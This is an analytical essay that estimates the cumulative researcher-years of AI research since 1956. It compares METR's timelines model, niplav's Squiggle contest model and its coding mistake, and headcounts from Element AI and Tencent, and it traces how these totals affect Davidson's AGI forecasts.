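Forecasting models need a labour series that runs into the future. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which Thomas Kwa wrote for the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, uses this equation:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do 99% of all research tasks, the same number of people counts as a hundred times as much labour as it would if AI could do none.

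Kwa assumes that the workforce, L, doubles every year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year after that. Every simulation uses the same series for L, so the spread of results doesn't reflect uncertainty about workforce growth. By mid-2032, the median date for 99% automation, L is about 11 times its level at the start of 2026. If α is about 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, this growth raises research output to only about 1.7 times its starting level. Automation multiplies effective labour by a further factor of 50 to 75 over the same period.

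Labour has a weight of 12% to 35% in this model, compared with about a third in Ho and Whitfill's calculation and 80% in Douglas and Verstyuk's. The 80% figure comes from a broad industry in which most spending goes on pay, while the others are guesses about AI companies that spend heavily on computing power. An error in estimated workforce growth could therefore matter several times as much in one model as in another.

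METR's model doesn't state a cumulative stock of past research, because the current value of S stands in for it. But the equation implies one. Write R for yearly research output, which is everything on the right-hand side except S^(1−β). Then S^β increases at the rate βR. If the equation has always held and S started near zero, the total of all past research output is S^β/β. Dividing this by the current value of R gives

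total / R = 1 / (βg)

where g is the growth rate of S. Kwa assumes that S was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, so g is ln 5, or 1.61, and that β is between 0.3 and 1. All past research therefore equals between 0.6 and 2.1 years of work at the rate of January 2026.

A headcount that had always grown by 11% a year would give a total of nearly ten years' work at its current size. The METR figure is much smaller because R includes computing power and automated labour, which have both grown very quickly. Even if a research stock were published for a forecasting model, it would probably not be measured in researcher-years. Kwa also doubts that anyone can test the METR model on data from before 2026, since AI did little of the research before 2025.

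Other models measure research input in a similar way. Epoch's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI automation affects the economy and includes hardware and software research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) explains that *GATE* and a 2023 model by Davidson calculate research input from the share of research tasks that AI has automated and the computing power available for experiments and for automation. Both then use a growth equation with diminishing returns to convert this input into software progress.

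### From one subfield or company to all of AI

Combining a growth rate from one of these studies with a headcount for the whole field may not give a reliable total since 1956. The next table calculates that total from a round figure of 100,000 researchers today. The last column gives the number of researchers that each rate implies for 1956.

| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | Total researcher-years since 1956 | Researchers in 1956 |
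|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff, 2022–2025 | 134% | 118,000 | fewer than 1 |
| Computer vision authors, 2012–2022 | 89% | 157,000 | fewer than 1 |
| Reinforcement learning authors, 2015–2019 | 58% | 220,000 | fewer than 1 |
| SAT solver authors, 1997–2018 | 9% | 1.20 million | 300 |
| Linear programming authors, 1998–2018 | 8% | 1.37 million | 600 |
| Effective US researchers, 1948–2014 | 5% | 1.93 million | 3,000 |

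The largest total is about 16 times the smallest, although the headcount is the same in every row. None of the rates gives a believable number of researchers for 1956. OpenAI's rate implies that less than 14 years ago the field consisted of one person.

The fast series all start when the company or method was new. They count people who moved from elsewhere in AI as growth and omit their earlier work. For example, OpenAI's data would leave out the twenty years a researcher spent on expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) before joining in 2023. The slower series fit the length of AI's history better, but that is no reason to trust them, since two cover specialised areas of software and the third covers research of every kind.

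Adding several subfields together wouldn't solve the problem, because the sum would count some people twice and still leave out those who worked on planning, robotics or expert systems.

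## A 2025 simulation of the running total since 1956

niplav's model avoids adding up subfields by projecting a single headcount for the whole of AI. It starts in 1956, calculates the number of researchers in each year to 2025 and adds the 70 numbers together. The result is a total of about 150,000 to 5.4 million researcher-years, with a mean of 1.7 million.

### A contest entry with unsourced growth rates

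niplav wrote the model for a contest that QURI, a group that develops estimation software, held in February 2025 with a $300 prize. The contest was for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few guessed quantities. QURI preferred new ideas to thorough research and suggested that 20 minutes might be enough to produce a winning entry. niplav gives no sources for the growth rates and doesn't define an AI researcher.

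niplav wrote the first version of the model by hand, and the contest thread, *$300 Fermi Model Competition*, gives its result as 380,000 to 6.3 million, with a mean of 1.5 million. niplav then asked the language model Claude for improvements and gave the first version to Squiggle AI with some suggestions. This QURI tool uses Claude to write programs in Squiggle, a language for calculating with uncertain quantities. The second version added slower growth during the AI winters. Its lower limit is less than half that of the first version, but its mean is slightly higher.

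*Introducing Squiggle AI*, the announcement of the tool, tells users not to trust the tool's default ranges or key assumptions, because they are often overconfident and different runs can produce very different results. It isn't clear which of the final ranges came from niplav and which from the tool.

*Evaluation Results* ranks the entry seventh out of eight, but the rank is weak evidence of how accurate it is. Surprise made up 40% of the score, and Claude, which judged the entries, didn't find the result surprising. Claude gave the model 7 out of 10 for robustness but noted that the growth rates lacked sources.

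### The inputs

niplav enters each uncertain quantity as a range, such as "1.08 to 1.15" for growth of 8 to 15% a year. Squiggle's *Dist*, a page of the language's documentation, explains that "to" creates a lognormal distribution with 5% of its values below the range and 5% above it. The median of such a distribution is the square root of the product of the two ends. For ordinary growth, that is √(1.08 × 1.15) = 1.114, or 11.4% a year.

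| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees at the Dartmouth workshop | 10 to 12 | 11 |
| AI researchers in 1956 for each attendee | 4 to 5 | 4.5 |
| Yearly growth in ordinary periods before 2012 | 8% to 15% | 11.4% |
| Yearly growth in the winters, 1974–1980 and 1987–1993 | −5% to +10% | 2.2% |
| Yearly growth from 2012 | 15% to 40% | 26.9% |

The first two rows give 40 to 60 researchers in 1956, with a median of 49. niplav doesn't explain the multiplier of four to five, though it presumably accounts for people who worked on AI but weren't at Dartmouth. Starting from Davidson's ten researchers instead would make the total about a fifth as large.

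### The central path

Setting every input to its median gives a central path that is easy to follow by hand. The headcount grows at 11.4% a year for 18 years, from 49 in 1956 to about 345 in 1974. It reaches about 390 at the end of the first winter in 1980, 840 in 1987 and 960 at the end of the second winter in 1993. Nineteen more ordinary years bring it to about 7,500 in 2012. Over the whole period there are 44 years of ordinary growth, 12 of winter growth and 13 of growth at the modern rate, so the headcount in 2025 is

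49 × 1.1145^44 × 1.0223^12 × 1.2689^13 ≈ 166,000

The table shows how many researcher-years the model adds in each period along this path. The total is about 864,000.

| Period | Researcher-years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1973 | 2,600 | 0.3% |
| 1974–1980, first winter | 2,600 | 0.3% |
| 1981–1986 | 3,500 | 0.4% |
| 1987–1993, second winter | 6,300 | 0.7% |
| 1994–2011 | 94,500 | 11% |
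| 2012–2025 | 755,000 | 87% |

The field's first 38 years contribute less than 2% of the total, while 2025 contributes 19%. niplav submitted the model in February 2025 but counted all of that year. On the central path, the total through the end of 2024 is about 700,000.

The large recent share makes the total weaker evidence on niplav's question about alternatives to deep learning. In this model, 87% of the work dates from 2012 or later, when much of the field was already working on deep learning. The search for alternatives before then comes to about 109,000 researcher-years, far below the headline figure of 1.7 million. (Some earlier researchers worked on neural networks, and some later ones on other methods, so the division is rough.)

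### A missing winter in the code

The figure for 1994–2011 is too high because of a mistake in the code. The program has a separate formula for each period, and each formula calculates the headcount from 1956 onwards. For 1994 to 2011, the program reuses the formula for the years between the two winters, which applies ordinary growth to every year after 1980, as if the second winter had not happened.

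On the central path, the headcount jumps from about 960 in 1993 to 1,790 in 1994, when it should be about 1,070. It then grows to 11,300 in 2011. The formula for 2012 onwards includes both AI winters correctly, so the headcount falls by a third, to 7,500, in 2012, the first year of the deep learning boom. It doesn't pass its 2011 level until 2014.

Correcting the formula lowers the central total by about 4%, from 864,000 to 826,000 researcher-years. The headcounts from 2012 onwards, which make up most of the total, don't change. The mistake makes every headcount from 1994 to 2011 about 68% too high, so it affects the history more than the total.

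The program also includes a test that fails with the program's own inputs. The test checks that there were fewer researchers in 1975 than in 1973, as one might expect in an AI winter. But the code applies ordinary growth until 1974, and even the winter growth rate is more likely to be positive than negative. On the central path, the headcount is 14% higher in 1975 than in 1973. Claude still praised the program for including tests, and one of its assessments gave the program nine out of ten for logical consistency.

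### Why the mean is twice the median

The published mean of 1.7 million is about twice the central total of 864,000. A gap like this is expected when growth rates are uncertain, because growth compounds, so a high rate adds more to the total than a low rate removes. If the other inputs stay at their medians, ordinary growth of 8% instead of 11.4% lowers the total by about 640,000, while growth of 15% raises it by about 2.5 million.

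Squiggle runs the calculation many times with different random values for the inputs, so a few runs combine high rates in several periods. The total would be about 43,000 with every input at the bottom of its range and about 25 million with every input at the top. Runs near the top are rare, but they raise the mean and barely affect the median.

The central total is close to the median of the simulation. A lognormal approximation based on niplav's inputs gives a 90% range of about 140,000 to 5.3 million and a mean of just under 1.7 million, both close to the published figures. About 70% of the runs should give a total below the mean, so a value around 0.86 million, or 0.83 million after correcting the mistake, is more typical of this model than 1.7 million. The mean is better for calculations that need an expected number of researcher-years, but it depends heavily on the upper ends of ranges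 that niplav did not source.

### Which range matters most

The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time while the others stay at their medians. The results come from the code as niplav published it, with the mistake uncorrected.

| Input | Total at the low end | Total at the high end | High total divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 1956, 40 to 60 | 0.71 million | 1.06 million | 1.5 |
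| Ordinary growth, 8% to 15% | 0.22 million | 3.41 million | 15 |
| Winter growth, −5% to +10% | 0.38 million | 1.99 million | 5 |
| Growth from 2012, 15% to 40% | 0.41 million | 2.18 million | 5 |

Ordinary growth before 2012 matters most, even though nearly all the work came later. Its range is narrow, but it compounds over 44 years. Growing at 15% instead of 8% for that long multiplies the 2025 headcount by (1.15/1.08)^44, or about 16. Growing at 40% instead of 15% for 13 years multiplies it by about 13. The difference between these two inputs is larger for the total than for the final headcount, because faster growth before 2012 raises every later year's headcount by the same factor, whereas faster growth after 2012 has little effect on the headcount in early years such as 2014.

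The model also makes ordinary growth more important by drawing one rate per run and using it in all three ordinary periods, so a run that uses 15% for the 1960s also uses 15% for the 2000s. Drawing a separate rate for each period would let high and low values partly cancel, narrowing the published range to roughly 200,000 to 3.7 million. A single rate makes some sense if the uncertainty is about who counts as a researcher, because the same definition would apply throughout, but less if it is about how quickly the field grew in different decades.

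niplav wanted the headcounts to be less uncertain in the early years and close to the present, where the data are better. The program does add random variation that changes over time in this way, but the amounts are tiny. The standard deviation is at most about 14 people, in a year when the central headcount is 7,500. The growth rates produce almost all the uncertainty, and it increases every year. In 1974, the 90% range for the headcount extends from a little over half the median to a little under twice the median. By 2025, it extends from about 21,000 to 1.3 million. The model is therefore most uncertain about the present, which is the easiest time to count researchers. A recent headcount would narrow the range far more than better information about the 1950s, but niplav didn't use one.

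### How much the winters matter

The two winters contribute only about 9,000 researcher-years to the central total, but they lower it substantially. If the field had grown at the ordinary rate through both, it would have had about 21,000 researchers in 2012 instead of 7,500, and the total would be 2.3 million researcher-years, or 2.8 times the corrected central total. Almost all of the difference comes from after 2012, since each missing researcher in 1993 means more than 170 missing in 2025.

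Working back from a known headcount would remove almost all of this effect. If there were 7,500 researchers in 2012 with or without the winters, the winters would raise the total by less than 1%. The winters greatly affect niplav's total only because the model isn't corrected against a later headcount.

Growth in the number of researchers also probably didn't slow as much as niplav assumes. Researchers can stay in a field when funding and interest fall. In Sinick and Muehlhauser's data, the number of AI papers at least doubled every five years through both winters. *Do PageRank-based author rankings outperform simple citation counts?* (2015) also describes a gradual rise in AI papers, from a few dozen a year in the 1960s to almost 17,000 in 2006. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) finds that author numbers in computer science as a whole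 grew continuously, with a spurt that began in the late 1980s, as the second winter was starting.

None of these sources counts AI researchers, and computer science could have grown while AI shrank. Still, they make growth of 2% a year through the winters look too low.

The count of 17,000 papers in 2006 also allows a check on the central path, which has about 3,900 researchers that year after correction. At about three authors per paper, roughly midway between the averages for 1990 and 2021, the papers would list about 51,000 names, so each researcher would have to appear on an average of 13 papers. Even with the 6,600 researchers in the uncorrected version, the average would be about eight. The database may define AI broadly, and some co-authors worked mainly in other fields, but the central headcount for 2006 is very probably too low.

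Growth after 2012 may be too high. The central rate is 27% a year, well above the 9% that Stanford HAI reports for AI papers from 2013 to 2024 and the 21% for attendance at the largest conferences from 2011 to 2018. If the model also underestimates the headcount before 2012, the two errors push the 2025 headcount in opposite directions, and 166,000 could still be about right. In that case, more of the work took place before 2012 than the model implies, and the total would be larger than 0.83 million.

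## The estimates on one scale, and the inputs that separate them

Only niplav states a cumulative total, so comparing the other estimates with it requires calculating theirs. A total can be calculated from a dated headcount and an assumed number of researchers in 1956, which Davidson takes to be ten. The two headcounts determine the average growth rate, and dividing the later headcount by that rate gives the total.

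### From headcounts to totals

Davidson's smaller headcount is Element AI's 22,400 conference authors, which he dates to 2019. Growing from 10 to 22,400 in 63 years takes a continuous rate of

g = ln(22,400 / 10) / 63 = 0.1224

or 13.0% a year. The total by 2019 is therefore (22,400 − 10) / 0.1224, or about 183,000 researcher-years. The larger headcount is Tencent's 200,000 people in industry in 2017. It implies a rate of 0.1624, or 17.6% a year, and a total of about 1.23 million. (Using the correct year for Element AI's count, 2018, lowers the first total to 180,000.)

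Neither total reaches 2025, the last year of niplav's simulation. If each headcount kept growing at its own rate, there would be about 46,700 conference authors and 733,000 people in industry by 2025, bringing the totals to 0.38 million and 4.5 million.

The table applies the same method to the other headcounts that cover all or a large part of the field, always starting from ten people in 1956.

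| Who is counted | Headcount | Total by that year | Total by 2025 | Origin of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| niplav's simulated researchers, mean | – | – | 1.7 million (0.15 to 5.4 million) | Stated by niplav |
| The same, with every input at its median and the code corrected | – | – | 0.83 million | Calculated |
| Authors at six leading venues, AI Impacts' survey list | 21,800 in 2022 | 0.19 million | 0.27 million | Calculated |
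| Authors at 21 leading conferences, Element AI | 22,400 in 2019 | 0.18 million | 0.38 million | Calculated |
| People in the AI industry, Tencent | 200,000 in 2017 | 1.2 million | 4.5 million | Calculated |
| Authors of AI articles of all kinds, from ETO's article count | 280,000 in 2019 | 1.7 million | 4.6 million | Calculated |
| AI developers worldwide, scaled up from CSET's US figure | 1.1 million in 2026 | 6.6 million | 5.6 million | Calculated |
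| Industry and universities, Tencent | 300,000 in 2017 | 1.8 million | 6.9 million | Calculated |

The totals calculated from counts of authors at leading venues are below 0.4 million researcher-years by 2025, and those calculated from broader counts are between 4.5 and 6.9 million. The simulation's total falls between these two groups.

The broader counts agree quite well even though they come from company data, publications and job postings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they count different people and the figure of 280,000 authors depends on a guess that each person wrote three articles a year. One useful check on their growth is to extend Tencent's two headcounts to 2026 at their own growth rates. This gives about 0.86 million people in industry, or 1.4 million with universities, and the figure of 1.1 million based on CSET's method falls between the two. Growth of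 about 18% a year therefore seems believable for everyone who builds AI systems, though it is much less certain that all these people were doing research.

### Comparing totals for the same date

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the estimates end in different years. The simulation's mean of 1.7 million researcher-years is about nine times the 183,000 calculated from Element AI's headcount, but the smaller total stops six years earlier. Extending it to 2025 cuts the ratio to about four and a half.

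The simulation's corrected central path, 0.83 million researcher-years, is a fairer comparison than its mean for totals calculated from a single growth path. The central path includes all the work done in 2025, whereas the formula used for those totals stops when the headcount reaches its 2025 value. Adding up whole years instead would raise the Element AI total from 0.38 to 0.41 million and the Tencent industry total from 4.5 to 4.9 million. The central path would then be only twice the Element AI total.

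The two were closer still at the end of 2019, when the corrected central path had accumulated about 230,000 researcher-years and the Element AI series 194,000. Most of the later difference arises because the simulation's headcount grows by 27% a year after 2012, while the Element AI series continues to grow at 13%.

This makes the years since the last count important. If both of Davidson's headcounts are right and the number of researchers then grew by 9% a year, the rate at which AI papers grew between 2013 and 2024, the totals by 2025 would be 0.36 million for conference authors and 3.5 million for industry. At 27% a year, they would be 0.48 million and 6.0 million. The growth rate affects the industry total more, partly because Tencent's count is two years older.

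### What separates the two headcount-based totals

At their original dates, the Tencent industry total is 6.7 times the Element AI total. The starting headcount of ten is negligible beside the final ones, so this ratio has two parts:

(200,000 / 22,400) × (0.1224 / 0.1624) = 8.9 × 0.75 = 6.7

Tencent's larger headcount alone would make the total about nine times as large. Faster growth offsets about a quarter of that difference, so the total is nearly seven times as large.

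Neither source measured growth since 1956, so their different growth rates are not a separate disagreement. The rates differ because both series start from ten people and one ends at a much larger number. If Tencent's count had also been for 2019, faster growth would still have offset 22% of the difference. The two-year gap between the counts accounts for only the last few percentage points. Almost all of the difference between the totals therefore comes from who was counted.

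The assumption that both series start with ten people is also questionable. A definition broad enough to include everyone at an AI start-up would presumably include the programmers and technicians who supported AI research in 1956. If the broad headcount had always been 8.9 times the narrow one, it would have started at 89, both series would have grown at the same rate, and their totals would differ by the full factor of 8.9. Starting the Tencent series from 50 people, near the middle of niplav's range, raises its 2017 total from 1.23 million to 1.47 million.

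By 2025 the gap has widened to a factor of twelve, because the Tencent series grows faster after its last count and the projection covers eight years instead of six. Faster growth lowers the total up to the date of a known headcount, but raises it once the calculation continues past that date.

The range widens further if only the 4,000 or so authors whose research had a notable impact count as AI researchers. The same method then gives about 42,000 researcher-years by 2019. This is a crude quality adjustment, since it gives everyone else a weight of zero, but it shows that a headcount far smaller than Element AI's 22,400 is defensible.

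### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the Element AI series, with ten researchers in 1956, 22,400 in 2019 and a total of 183,000 researcher-years. Each row changes one assumption. The middle column keeps the 2019 headcount at 22,400, except in rows that change the headcount. The last column projects forward from 1956 without using the 2019 headcount, at 13% a year unless the row gives another rate.

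| Change | Total with the 2019 headcount known | Total projected forward from 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 people in 2019 instead of 22,400 | 1.27 million | 183,000 |
| Growth of 7% a year throughout | 326,000 | 10,000 |
| Growth of 16% a year throughout | 151,000 | 775,000 |
| Count work up to 2025 instead of 2019 | 381,000 | 381,000 |
| Growth of 27% a year from 2012 | 115,000 | 249,000 |
| 50 researchers in 1956 instead of ten | 231,000 | 914,000 |
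| Ten researchers already in 1945 | 215,000 | 703,000 |
| Growth of 2.2% a year in the two AI winters | 156,000 | 57,000 |

Given a recent headcount, the definition of a researcher affects the total most, changing it by a factor of seven. The overall growth rate and the end date each change it by a factor of about two. The boom after 2012 lowers the total by 37%, and the number of researchers in 1956 raises it by 26%. The start date and the winters each change it by about 15%.

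Projecting forward ranks the inputs very differently. The range of growth rates changes the total by a factor of 75, the starting headcount by five, the start date by nearly four and the winters by about three. The definition affects the total only through how many people the estimator counts in 1956, because the method doesn't use a recent headcount.

Davidson uses growth rates of 7% and 16% for his low-end and high-end forecasts. Working back from 22,400 researchers at 7% a year gives 316 in 1956, which is too many, and working back at 16% gives two, which is too few. If there were between 10 and 50 researchers in 1956, growth must have averaged between 10% and 13% a year, and steady growth at those rates gives a total of between 183,000 and 231,000 researcher-years. Estimates that roughly agree on the headcount at both ends therefore can't differ much on average growth, though they can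 differ more on when the growth took place.

**The boom after 2012.** With both headcounts fixed, assuming growth of 27% a year from 2012 lowers the total, because it implies a smaller field before then, with about 4,200 researchers in 2012 instead of 9,500. When projecting forward, the same growth raises the total. The evidence for a boom this strong is mixed, since the number of AI papers grew much more slowly than 27% a year.

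Accounting for the AI winters has a similar effect. If growth slowed to 2.2% in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, it must have averaged 15.7% in the other years to reach 22,400 by 2019, and the total falls by 14%. Douglas and Verstyuk note that people sometimes date the second winter from 1987 to 2000, which would lower the total by 20%. These corrections are fairly small given how much of the field's history the winters cover. Without a recent headcount to correct the projection, the shorter winters lower the total by 69%.

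Davidson considers 1945 and 1650 as alternatives to a 1956 start date. He dates the first digital computer to 1945, and says philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols in 1650. Ten philosophers working continuously from 1650 to 1956 would have added 3,060 researcher-years, less than 2% of the total by 2019. But starting in 1650 nearly halves his central forecast based on calendar years, from 4.2% to 2.3%, if each of those years counts fully.

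At the other extreme, counting only work since 2000 lowers the total by about 10%, so the total depends little on whether earlier research is considered relevant to modern AI.

### Estimates that cannot be converted

The other sources measured something useful but lack at least one figure needed for a worldwide total.

Sinick and Muehlhauser give AI's share of computer science but not the number of computer science researchers worldwide. Their US figures imply 2,700 AI researchers, which would give roughly 28,000 researcher-years for the United States by 2014, but Sinick and Muehlhauser don't say what share of the world's AI researchers worked there.

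They also give membership figures for three professional societies: more than 1,000 in one for AI, more than 2,000 in one for neural networks and about 7,000 in one for computational intelligence. Treating these as headcounts would give totals from about 12,000 to 62,000 researcher-years. But researchers can join several societies or none, and members don't have to do research, so these totals aren't even reliable lower limits.

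Their proxy for growth, 3.3% a year, can't fill the gap either, because working back at that rate from 22,400 AI researchers in 2019 gives nearly 2,900 in 1956, when the field was just starting.

If each of the 27,396 attendees that AI Impacts counted in 2018 were a separate researcher, the formula would give a total of about 215,000, close to the total based on Element AI's count of authors. But properly converting attendance into a number of researchers would require the average number of conferences per person, the share of attendees who did research and the share of researchers who attended. Errors in these figures could partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

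Douglas and Verstyuk don't give AI's share of the US computing workforce in each decade or the number of researchers in other countries. Their model works with an unknown share if it stays constant, but calculating a cumulative total requires the share itself. If AI's share were 10% instead of 2%, the total would be five times as large.

They also question whether AI's share of computing power is well defined, since other computing research can benefit AI. The same difficulty applies to counting researchers, since someone who designs a faster method for multiplying matrices may help AI a great deal without working on it. More data would not settle whether to count that person.

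Davidson's preferred growth rate has no matching headcount. The studies by Epoch AI and by Besiroglu cover only particular areas. Converting the stock of past research implied by METR's forecasting model into researcher-years would require separating the human contribution from those of computing power and automation.

### Total effort and forecasts based on percentage growth

Who counts as a researcher matters far more for the total than for Davidson's preferred forecast. Replacing Element AI's headcount with Tencent's multiplies the total by nearly seven, but it raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 8.7% to 10.0%.

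The growth rate moves the two results in opposite directions. With 22,400 researchers in 2019, raising growth from 7% to 16% cuts the total from 326,000 to 151,000 but increases the forecast from 6.0% to 9.7%.

Steady growth is a strong assumption that can be tested against the simulation. On niplav's corrected central path, the total was about 230,000 researcher-years by the end of 2019, and there were about 50,600 researchers in 2020. That year's work therefore added 22% to the total, compared with the 9% it would have added if the field had always grown by 9% a year.

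If growth falls to 9% in both fields after 2020, Davidson's method, with his central first-trial probability, gives about a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 for the field with steady growth and 10% for the one that has just had a boom. The boom adds failed trials, which lower the forecast, but this effect is smaller than that of the faster percentage growth in cumulative researcher-years that follows. Multiplying all the headcounts by nine would leave both forecasts unchanged.

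The definition of a researcher can still affect the forecast indirectly if some kinds of researcher have increased in number faster than others. Element AI's count of self-described specialists grew much faster in one year than its count of conference authors. If such a difference lasted, it would change the forecast. A broader definition that added the same proportion of people every year would leave the forecast unchanged.

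### Forecasts based on absolute researcher-years

The size of the total matters again if every researcher-year has the same chance of producing AGI. Douglas and Verstyuk give some support for thinking in absolute amounts when they justify using headcount as an input. They suggest that scientists produce ideas at a roughly constant rate, so twice as many scientists have twice as many ideas. That doesn't show that each idea brings AGI equally close, and Davidson rejects treating each researcher-year as a trial with the same chance of success.

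The Element AI series totals about 207,000 researcher-years by 2020, and the Tencent industry series about 2.0 million. If the first researcher-year had a one in 10 million chance of success and both headcounts grow by 11% a year after 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 9% with the Element AI series and 53% with the Tencent series. The growth rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the size of the field.

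At 11% growth, the smaller field would take about 20 years to accumulate the larger field's total for 2020. According to a note in Open Philanthropy's original edition of Davidson's report, using absolute researcher-years puts almost all the probability within one or two factors of ten in total effort, and exponential growth concentrates most of it in a period of about 20 years. Under the formula, the chance that AGI has already arrived rises from 25% to 75% while the total grows ninefold, which takes 21 years at 11% growth. A dispute about who counts as a researcher could therefore move the forecast by about 20 years, the full length of its most likely period.

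This depends on how the one in 10 million is chosen. A forecaster could instead set the first-trial probability to give AI a 25% chance of success in its first century, as Davidson's central value does when trials are calendar years. A field nine times as large would then get a first-trial probability about a ninth as large, so its size would again cancel out.

With the Element AI series growing at 13% throughout, this method gives a 2.4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. With the Tencent series growing at 17.6%, it gives 1.2%. Faster growth now lowers the forecast, because it moves more of the century's work to the decades after 2036. (It also implies 112 million AI researchers by 2056, a good reason not to take the second figure seriously.)

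The absolute total is most useful for comparing AI with other projects. Davidson suggests collecting data on how many researcher-years other ambitious technologies took, but he doesn't use this method himself. Suppose they typically took a million. By 2025, AI would have used 38% of that according to the Element AI series, and four and a half times that according to the Tencent industry series. The comparison would be meaningful only if every project's total counted the same kinds of worker. For example, a figure for the Apollo programme that included engineers and technicians couldn't be compared with a count of authors at AI conferences.
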